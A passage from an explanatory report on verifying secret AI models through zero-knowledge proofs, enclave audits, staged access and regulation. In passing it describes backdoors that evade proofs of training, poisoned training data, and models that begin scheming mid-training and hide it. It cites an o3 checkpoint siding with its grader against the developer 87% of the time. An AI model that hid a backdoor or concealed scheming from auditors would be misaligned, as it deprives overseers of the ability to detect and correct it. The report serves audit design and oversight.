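The neuron in the previous section had weights of 0.7 and −0.2, a constant of 0.1 and inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, which gave an output of 0.56. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.09, so it stays between 0.47 and 0.65. If the insurer paid every claim with an output above 0.4, no change of that size could turn the payment into a refusal.

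In a deeper network, the limits on one layer's outputs help determine the limits on the next. The non-linear step is the difficult part, and PANDA encloses it between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's total can be between −1 and 3, and the neuron replaces negative totals with zero. The upper line runs from an output of 0 at a total of −1 to an output of 3 at a total of 3. At a total of 0, this line allows an output up to 0.75, although the real output is 0. This excess can add up from layer to layer.

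The verifier must also be sure that each line stays on the correct side of the curve across the whole range, which contains infinitely many points. For the S-shaped functions that some networks use, Zhong and colleagues show that checking four points is enough. The line and the curve come closest either at one of the two ends of the range or where they run parallel, which happens at no more than two points. The developer searches for good lines outside the proof and proves only that the chosen ones are valid, which saves much of the work.

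The largest networks Zhong and colleagues tested recognise handwritten digits. On one processor core, a proof about one image took just under four minutes for a ReLU network and about five and a half minutes for networks with S-shaped activation functions. Verification took 10 to 14 seconds. These timings come from versions of the protocols that do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that hiding them would multiply the proving time by only a small constant.

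As with other proofs, the certificate covers a rounded version of the model. PANDA confirmed every result that the ordinary calculation had certified, but Zhong and colleagues checked the effect of rounding only by experiment. Another recent system, Azkaban, proves that rounding cannot invalidate the certificate, though its proofs are slower and larger.

#### Certificates based on random changes

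*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) describes a method that avoids the computation needed for an exact certificate. It runs the secret network on verifiably random inputs, which the developer cannot steer, and proves the results. In tests on small artificial networks, it distinguished fair models from unfair ones.

A probabilistic certificate gives a weaker guarantee. If 1,000 random changes to a claim all leave the decision unchanged, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such changes would alter it. An attacker will search for the changes that do alter it, so random tests are reasonable evidence about typing errors and measurement noise but poor evidence about deliberate attacks.

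#### Why local certificates do not cover all inputs

The insurer could obtain exact certificates for many claims. Suppose the reviewer draws 1,000 fresh claims and the insurer proves local robustness for 900 of them. Hoeffding's inequality then lets the reviewer be fairly confident that at least 85% of claims from the same source are robust. But an attacker can still pick a claim from the rest, or invent one unlike any in the sample.

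No useful classifier can be robust at every input. If the insurer pays claims that score above 0.8, some possible claims will score just above 0.8, and a tiny change to one of them will reverse the decision. A general statement of robustness would have to exclude such borderline cases, and the two sides would have to agree on which cases those are.

Even local robustness is hard to decide. Zhong and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-hard for neural networks. PANDA can certify many robust inputs, but not all of them. When it fails to certify an input, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model is fragile there or PANDA's bounds were too loose.

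A certificate's coverage also depends on the distance measure used. A limit of 0.1 on each number in a claim gives little assurance against a clinic that changes one number a lot or adds a sentence to the notes. The contractor's reference number would probably be too large a change for the certificate to cover. The certificate does rule out a backdoor triggered by small changes to the certified claim. But if the model belongs to a class that can hide an undetectable backdoor of this kind, even an honest developer could almost never obtain a certificate, as explained earlier.

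### What a proof of training leaves open

Since testing the finished model has these gaps, a reviewer might instead ask for a proof of training. With this proof, the developer cannot edit the weights by hand afterwards, use a different procedure, skip a compute-intensive step or train on data outside the committed set.

Early work concentrated on making zero-knowledge proofs of training possible. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed a special proof for ReLU units and combined the proofs for different layers and training steps without having to follow the order in which training performs them. They knew of no earlier proof of training that could handle networks with millions of weights. Computing time is still a serious obstacle. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) estimate that a step-by-step proof for VGG-11,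 an image classifier, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

#### The data

The committed data may have been bad from the start. Tan and colleagues assume that the committed data are authentic, as other work on proofs of training does, so forged data fall outside their threat model. If the insurer's contractor adds some false claims before committing, each with the secret reference number and the label "approve", honest training on those data may produce the backdoor, and the proof of training would still be valid.

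The same gap affects proofs about privacy. One of the vulnerable schemes proves that a developer used differential privacy to limit the influence of any one record. Luck and colleagues showed that the developer could weaken this protection for chosen people by altering the training data. The proof covered the procedure, but the protection also depended on an unchecked assumption about the data. The commit-first remedy does not help here because the developer has to supply the training data, and the reviewer cannot replace them with a fresh sample.

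Independent parties could vouch for the data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, and the developer could prove that every record in the training set has a valid signature from a different person. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of data forging. In the insurer's case, clinics or patients could sign past claims. This would make it harder for the contractor to invent records, but it would not catch a clinic that signed a false one.

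#### The random numbers

Training usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order. As Luck and colleagues describe these schemes in general, the random numbers are part of the developer's private input. The proof then shows that the developer used the numbers it committed to, but not that they were random. The developer can therefore still plant the backdoor in random Fourier features, described earlier, by tampering only with these numbers.

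In a better procedure, the developer would commit to the data first, then take a random seed from a public source or use one the reviewer helped generate. The training program would have to derive every random choice from that seed, including the starting weights. This would exclude backdoors that depend on chosen randomness. The developer would have to commit to the data first because a developer who already knew the seed could choose data to suit it.

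#### A cheaper substitute

Because complete proofs of training are so expensive, Tan and colleagues propose to measure something about the finished model instead. Their starting point is sharpness, which is the most that a small change to the weights can increase the model's loss on its training data:

sharpness = max [L(w + v) − L(w)] over all v no larger than ρ

Here w is the list of weights, v is a change to them, L is the loss, and ρ is a small limit. Models with low sharpness tend to do better on new data. A single measurement may not reveal that a model sits in a small flat area surrounded by steep ones, so Tan and colleagues apply a short series of changes, each based on a few training examples, and record the sharpness after each. They call the result directional sharpness. A zero-knowledge proof of directional sharpness for VGG-11 took about 89 minutes.

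In experiments, the measure flagged models with planted backdoors even when test accuracy and ordinary sharpness did not. It is therefore a promising extra check, but it has limits like those of other scanners. Its theoretical support covers only some kinds of departure from honest training. Like any efficient test, it cannot detect the backdoor in random Fourier features, even if the developer proves they calculated the score correctly.

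### Attacks without the weights

Zhong and colleagues mention white-box attacks as one reason for keeping weights secret, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a developer keep them secret during an audit. But the comparison by Djilani and colleagues showed that attackers can still succeed by sending queries or by reusing adversarial examples made on another model. The insurer's model needs protection against such attacks with or without a proof, so adversarial training and limits on the number of queries are still useful.

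Certificates may even help an attacker slightly, because the proved statement can reveal useful information. A FairProof certificate includes a lower bound on how much a customer's data would have to change to alter the decision. A clinic that collected many certificates could learn which claims' decisions might be easiest to change. The insurer could reduce this risk by proving only that the distance is above a fixed minimum.

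### Flaws in the proof system

All of this assumes that the proof system is sound. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that a dishonest prover could get false statements past a widely used kind of proof system. Polyhedra, a company that offers a version of it, quickly released a fix. The weak point is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces live challenges with hashes. Its usual security proof assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

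According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), that repair and a later one both require the program being checked to be less complex than the hash function. This does not suit every application, and Rothblum warned that other attacks may exist. Eylon Yogev, a computer scientist who helped develop the later repair, believed that someone could use the attack to steal money. Justin Thaler, another specialist in these proofs, thought that people were unlikely to choose vulnerable programs in practice, and he was more worried in the near term about ordinary programming errors. Khovratovich and colleagues note that such errors have already led to real attacks.

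The result gives a model auditor a reason to check both the proof and the program whose output it certifies. The attack depends on how that program is written, and two programs that always give the same output can differ in whether they allow it. The reviewer should therefore write the program or be able to read all of it. Some uses of the same technique are probably safe. PANDA, for example, uses a related protocol for its table lookups, and Khovratovich and colleagues do not think their attack applies to tasks that simple. A reviewer who takes part in the audit live can avoid the transformation by supplying the random challenges directly, but the insurer would then have to repeat the exchange for every other party that wanted to check its claim.

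## Can sealed hardware or supervised access protect both sides of an audit?

Sealed hardware can let a reviewer test a model while keeping the model secret from the reviewer and the test questions secret from the developer. Two outside organisations tested a commercial Google model this way in 2026. The method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but both sides have to trust the company that made the chip and whoever has physical access to the machine. Other arrangements, such as inviting reviewers to the developer's offices, rely more on trust between people.

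The sealed hardware is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a processor that the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. It can protect the reviewer's secrets as well as the developer's, whereas a zero-knowledge proof usually doesn't hide the test claims from the insurer. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study and reports that it found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 language models.

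### How an enclave audit works

If the insurer and its reviewer followed the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the audit would go like this:

1. The insurer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The reviewer gathers the test claims and the code that scores the answers.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
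3. The chip issues an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running in the enclave, and each side checks it.
4. Each side encrypts its material and sends it into the enclave.
5. Each side reads the other's code, except for any parts the other has hidden, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved, and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it. It then shuts down.

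If the two programs have to work closely together, each side can first give the other a mock model or a few invented claims to test with.

The attestation depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before running it, so any change to the software changes the hashes. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

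The signed list also includes a random number chosen by the reviewer, which shows that the attestation is new, and a public key that the enclave created when it started. The reviewer uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Without the key in the attestation, a dishonest operator could show the reviewer a genuine attestation from one machine and send the claims to another.

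A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, the software is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes. One honest person who does this can expose a substituted version. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, so both sides must trust the manufacturer for those.

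The insurer may also want to hide part of its code, since the code can reveal the model's design. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has a tool for this called syft-restrict. It checks that the hidden part uses only operations from an agreed list, such as adding tables of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data out of the enclave. The reviewer can then approve the code without reading all of it. But the check only limits where the claims can go, and would not reveal whether the insurer had hidden a second, more lenient model in the same code.

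### The double-blind pilots

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two enclave tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in Google's 2.5 family. Its partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, MLCommons (a consortium that develops AI benchmarks) and AVERI (a non-profit institute for AI auditing). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the project as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class.

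AVERI ran the first test with prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute then ran a test with its own private prompts, designed to make Gemini produce content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither organisation could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. In the first test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses themselves.

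The main published finding is that the procedure worked. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially and that nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned nothing from the pilots about how safe the model is.

The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues describes three limits. First, Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI could not inspect or automatically check all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and compare hashes, because Google uses private signing keys when it builds each version. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

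The last limit matters most because an enclave normally protects a customer from the cloud company that runs the machine, and here that company was Google, the developer under review. The arrangement protected AVERI's prompts well against accidentally entering Google's training data, but much less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. The insurer and its reviewer could avoid this problem by renting a machine from a cloud company that has no stake in the outcome.

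Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but this figure comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, not from the pilots. They found that legal agreements and code review now limit such audits more than computing does.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested the procedure with public stand-ins for their secrets. The model was GPT-2, an old open model, and the test data were five rows from a biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that went to moving the files and computing. At that pace, a reviewer who wanted to run 50 small experiments one after another would need more than 22 hours of joint meetings. The teams in the auditing games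 followed one clue to the next, which would be very slow if the developer had to approve each step.

### Testing a model's internals

The double-blind tests gave AVERI and Singapore's institute only the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that reviewers also need to study a model's internals to uncover latent risks. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave audit for this purpose. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four kinds of test that it would allow:

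- recording the model's activations;
- changing the activations to see how the answers change;
- computing gradients with respect to the input;
- tracking which of a model's specialised parts, or "experts", process each token.

The reviewer would send in the code for these tests and receive the results through a monitored exit, while the weights stayed inside.

Pour Demain tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight graphics processors and the UK institute's tool for recording activations. The enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the tool attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, explain that most of the delay comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the graphics processors. Normally, a single instruction makes a graphics processor replay a recorded series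 of operations for each token. The tool cannot work with these recordings, so the main processor has to issue hundreds of separate instructions instead.

These percentages leave out the time added by the tool itself. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds without the tool or the enclave, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. Most of the slowdown therefore came from looking inside the model, which would slow a reviewer's run on any machine.

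The trial is good evidence that a very large model can run in an enclave while a reviewer records its activations. There is less evidence that the monitored exit would stop a determined reviewer from taking the model out piece by piece. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design and describes the sealed hardware as ready for use. But it says the layer that would give reviewers measurements without the raw weights still has to be built and tested.

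Fine-tuning, which earlier sections described as the best check on a model's hidden abilities, should also be possible. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest in *Attestable Audits* (2025) that it could be done during the stage of their protocol that prepares a model for an audit.

### What leaves the enclave

Sealing the weights is pointless if the permitted results reveal them. In the simplest case, the insurer's model calculates a score from n facts about a claim:

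score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The gradient of this score with respect to the input is (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), the complete list of weights. A reviewer who could take out a single gradient would have the whole model. One gradient from a deep network reveals much less, but many could help someone copy the model or make adversarial examples.

Limiting how much data leaves the enclave would help protect the weights. At one byte each, GLM-5.1's weights would fill 744 gigabytes, so a reviewer who could take out only 100 megabytes could directly remove at most about 0.013% of them. But a list of inputs that fool the model would easily fit within that limit.

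A stricter filter releases only totals and averages. Trask and colleagues include this option in the general outline of their method, although AVERI received the full responses. Averages protect the model well but can hide serious faults. Suppose the insurer's model gets 50 of 1,000 test claims wrong, and all 50 come from a group of 100 patients with the same rare disease. The error rate is 5% overall but 50% for that group. A reviewer who receives only averages would miss this unless they had asked before the test for a separate error rate for that disease.

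In the experiment with sabotaging Claude models, averaging also hid evidence from the automated auditor. The insurer's reviewer should therefore ask for error rates by group and a random sample of complete answers, or at least for the right to run follow-up questions inside the enclave.

Before the test, the two sides also need to agree on whether the insurer can withhold a result it dislikes. If the insurer rents the machine, it can switch the machine off during a test, so the reviewer's report should mention any test that ended early.

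### Linking answers to the audited weights

The reviewer never sees the weights, so they can't tell whether the file in the enclave is the model that decides patients' claims. *Attestable Audits* addresses this by using enclaves both for the audit and for the model's everyday use.

At the end of the audit, the enclave publishes an attestation in a public log. It links the result to hashes of the weights, the test data and the scoring code. When the insurer later puts the model into use, it loads the weights into another enclave, which compares their hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that covers

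hash(M), p, x, R

where M is the model, p is the input, x is the model's answer and R is the audit result. A patient could use the statement to check that the audited model really did give this score to this claim. A zero-knowledge proof of inference can establish the same link, but Schnabl and colleagues note that such proofs are orders of magnitude slower.

The prototype was slow because its enclaves had no graphics processor. The tests used an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

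| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor, weights rounded to 4 bits | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, ordinary processor, weights rounded to 4 bits | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, graphics processor, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

*Figures from Schnabl and colleagues.*

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics processor. The enclave roughly doubled the cost of using an ordinary processor, and the rest of the difference came from the lack of a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with graphics processors to reduce the total to about five times the usual cost. The later measurements on GLM-5.1 suggest the extra cost can be much lower.

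A signed answer still leaves some things unverified. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes an enclave that signs each assessment of a funding application. In that design, a program outside the enclave first converts the application to a standard form and logs what it did. The insurer would need a similar step for bills and scans. The signature would cover the claim as it entered the enclave, so a patient would have to check separately that the insurer had entered it correctly. The insurer could also decide some claims with another model outside the enclave, and patients would notice only if they expected a signature with every decision.

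Running a whole service in enclaves is also harder than running a single audit. In a white paper on what it calls confidential inference, Anthropic sets out design principles for a service that protects users' data, the model's weights or both. The principles cover how to load the model, how to build the enclave's software and how attackers might get in.

#### Tang's proposal for X

Audrey Tang proposes an alternative to publishing the weights X is running. X would publish hashes of its weights, keep a record of tests, and place a copy of the weights in escrow with a third party for later release.

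The hash commits X to a specific set of weights. When the weights come out of escrow, anyone can hash them and check that the result matches the hash X gave at the time. Outsiders can then repeat the recorded tests and compare the results. X would know this in advance, so it would have good reason not to tamper with the record.

A hash cannot show which model X's servers are running, because X could publish the hash of one model and rank posts with another. With sealed hardware, the servers could provide an attestation that includes the hash of the weights they had loaded. Without that attestation, a later release would show that X had kept its promise about the file in escrow, but not that X had ever used the file to rank posts.

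The best delay before release depends on how quickly the model changes. A long delay limits misuse, as with opening any retired model, but it would be useless to a candidate who suspects, a week before an election, that the feed is hiding their posts. To answer such an urgent question, a reviewer would have to test the weights while they were still secret, for example in an enclave. If X changed its weights every day, it would also have to publish 365 hashes a year, and testing one version would reveal little about a version from several months later.

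### Comparison with zero-knowledge proofs

| | Enclave audit | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides have to trust | The chip maker, the machine's physical security and the software in the enclave | Mathematical assumptions and the proof software |
| Speed | About 7% slower than normal for GLM-5.1 | About nine seconds per token for Llama 4 Maverick |
| Largest model in the trials described here | 744 billion weights | 400.7 billion weights |
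| Test questions | Hidden from the developer | Usually visible to the developer |
| Model tested | Can be the ordinary version | Usually a rounded version |

An enclave is far more practical than a proof for testing a large model on thousands of questions or examining its internals. A proof is better when strangers need to check a claim years later, because they don't have to trust a chip maker or find out who had access to the machine.

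In 2025, researchers published several attacks that broke the protection of widely used enclaves. Some of the attacks required physical access to the machine. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. ANSSI still considers it a significant extra layer of defence, but one that cannot secure an entire system on its own.

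The machine's location therefore matters as well as its chip. If the machine is in the insurer's data centre, the insurer's staff have unlimited time alone with the hardware holding the reviewer's test claims. If it is in the reviewer's office, the model's weights are at risk in the same way.

A successful attack on an enclave could also do more damage than a flaw in a proof system. A soundness flaw would let the insurer prove something false, but would not in itself reveal the weights. Someone who breaks into an enclave could read the weights and the test claims, and someone who obtains the chip's secret key can forge attestations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a forged result more likely to be noticed, but also makes a leak more likely, because a failure in any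 one enclave exposes the secrets.

Neither method makes the test itself any better at finding a rare backdoor.

### Supervised access without enclaves

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers broadly agree that secure infrastructure can allow deeper outside scrutiny. It also reports that developers have put less in place than is possible. In the meantime, a developer can supervise the reviewer in person or release material in stages.

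#### Reviewers on site

A reviewer working at the developer's offices can read files, talk to staff and change the plan when something looks odd, without taking a copy of the model. For example, MINT Research reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the OpenAI agents' message board. They could not have done this with averages alone. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

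On-site work protects the developer better than the reviewer. The tests usually run on the developer's machines, so its staff can see the questions, and the reviewer has to trust that the systems they are shown are the real ones. The developer also has to trust the reviewer not to repeat what they learn, but it can control what they carry out of the building.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluation is common in other fields, such as nuclear power, but still underdeveloped in AI. Most outside evaluators of the largest models have had no access to developers' live internal systems. An enclave could not fully replace such access, because it can't show whether staff follow their own safety procedures. At the insurer, an on-site reviewer could watch clerks handle the claims the model passes to them and see whether they ever overrule its score.

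#### Access in stages

Staged access limits how much the developer has to disclose at once. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for outside evaluators, and RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, provides a matrix of access types and their risks.

Apollo Research has made a detailed proposal, summarised by MINT Research, for reviewing in stages how a model was trained. At the first stage, evaluators test checkpoints saved during training, and the developer can run a fixed set of tests on their behalf. The second stage adds the training data and records of the model's behaviour during training. At the third stage, evaluators study how the developer responded when it noticed warning signs.

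Apollo proposes starting with checkpoints because a model may begin to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it before the final version, the only one most evaluators see. In one experiment on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a late checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the figures are weak evidence about released models, but they show that behaviour can change greatly within a single run. To limit leaks, Apollo suggests using developer-controlled machines and restricting how fast data can leave them. The first trials could use an outdated training run.

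The developer may undermine any staged plan by refusing to go on to the next stage just when the results begin to look bad. The insurer and its reviewer could agree in advance on which results would trigger the next stage. For example, a gap of more than eight percentage points between two groups' approval rates could give the reviewer the right to search the training data.

Reviewers can do such a search without being given the data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how outsiders used its PySyft software to investigate a language model's private training data while the data stayed with EleutherAI, a research group. The approach is promising because training data proved so useful in the auditing games, but the developer still chooses which files to make available.

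#### Sequestered testing

A trusted public body can also hold the test data itself. NIST, the US standards agency, has announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on data they have not seen. The tests run in an isolated environment meant to keep those data out of training sets. The first three tasks involve image analysis.

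This arrangement protects the questions without an enclave, provided developers trust the agency with the model access the tests require. It also lets the agency compare many models on the same questions, which a reviewer hired by one developer usually can't do. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep both the model and the test data secure, and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

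## What access and what secrecy do laws and company commitments require?

Current rules call for developers to let outsiders examine their most capable models and also to guard the weights. EU law resolves the conflict between access and secrecy by giving secrets to regulators and chosen evaluators in confidence. American rules leave more to the companies. Six of them agreed in September 2026 to bring in outside auditors, and some have since argued with evaluators over what the evaluators may publish. None of the main texts lists a cryptographic proof as evidence that a model complies.

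### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model and to show the documents on request to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware that holds them.

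Under Article 92, the Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the provider's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but this wording seems broad enough to cover white-box access, perhaps on the provider's own machines. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

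Article 78 requires the authorities and anyone working for them to keep the provider's trade secrets and source code confidential. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. This resembles the disclosure to a chosen reviewer described in the first section, except that the developer does not choose the reviewer. The public learns only what the Commission decides it can publish.

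These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the duties only in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

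That chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

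After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning where this exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide this access through an interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, so evaluators need not receive a copy of the weights. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone and giving notice of vulnerabilities. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a signatory can't use its disclosure policy to delay publication for more than 30 business days.

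Under the same chapter, signatories should guard unreleased weights by keeping a register of every place the weights are stored, encrypting them, limiting how many people can reach them, and screening for insiders who might steal them. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights, and they never apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. The code therefore treats secrecy as a way to control risk.

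### A customer's right to an explanation

The insurer's model does one job, so the rules for general-purpose models don't cover it. A patient in the EU could instead rely on data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her a poor risk. The agency declined to explain the rating in full, citing trade secrets.

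The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

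The insurer would therefore have to tell a patient why the model scored a claim below 0.3 and denied it, but might not have to publish the weights or even the threshold. From the form of explanation the court suggested, patients and clinics acting for them would also learn which facts would change the outcome, and could use this to game the model. An authority weighing the interests could consider that risk, though the ruling gives no formula for doing so.

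The right is less certain for claims that go to a clerk. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score counts as an automated decision if the person using it relies on it heavily. If the clerk almost never overrules the model, those claims would probably fall under the rule too.

### American laws and promises

American policy called for both outside testing and protection of model weights before any statute did. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists the voluntary promises that seven companies made in July 2023, including testing by independent experts and spending on safeguards against cyberattacks and insider threats.

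California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, similarly requires large developers to publish a document explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why. The law does not require developers to give these third parties access.

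Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places safety, transparency and cybersecurity duties on large developers. They will have to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This wording does not stop a developer from authorising a reviewer's access, but the developer would probably have to secure the machine the reviewer uses as carefully as its own.

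#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
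- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. It set no dates at first, but in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

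Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not say who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is fair. A company could satisfy the current accord with a long investigation by critics or a narrow review by a firm that helped design the controls.

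Companies can also easily withdraw access they give governments voluntarily. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported that the US government announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test new models before release. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute might not get to test the two companies' next models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month. The institute has no legal power equivalent to Article 92.

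### The offer to host evaluators

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He proposed placing evaluators inside the companies so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would make the arrangement permanent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

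Amodei offered evaluators a right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two experts who doubted that this would work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought that reserving a right to redact at the outset already conceded too much. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected Anthropic to decide redactions on political and commercial grounds. Both also worried that evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff would become reluctant to criticise them.

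Chiodo added that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files would help them no more than none. Evaluators who work through an employee's account might also get more cautious answers from a model than other users would. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer AI company staff more cautiously.

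#### The open letter

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published its conditions in an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) summarises them, the conditions were:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor;
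- direct contact with the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish results;
- protection from retaliation;
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities.

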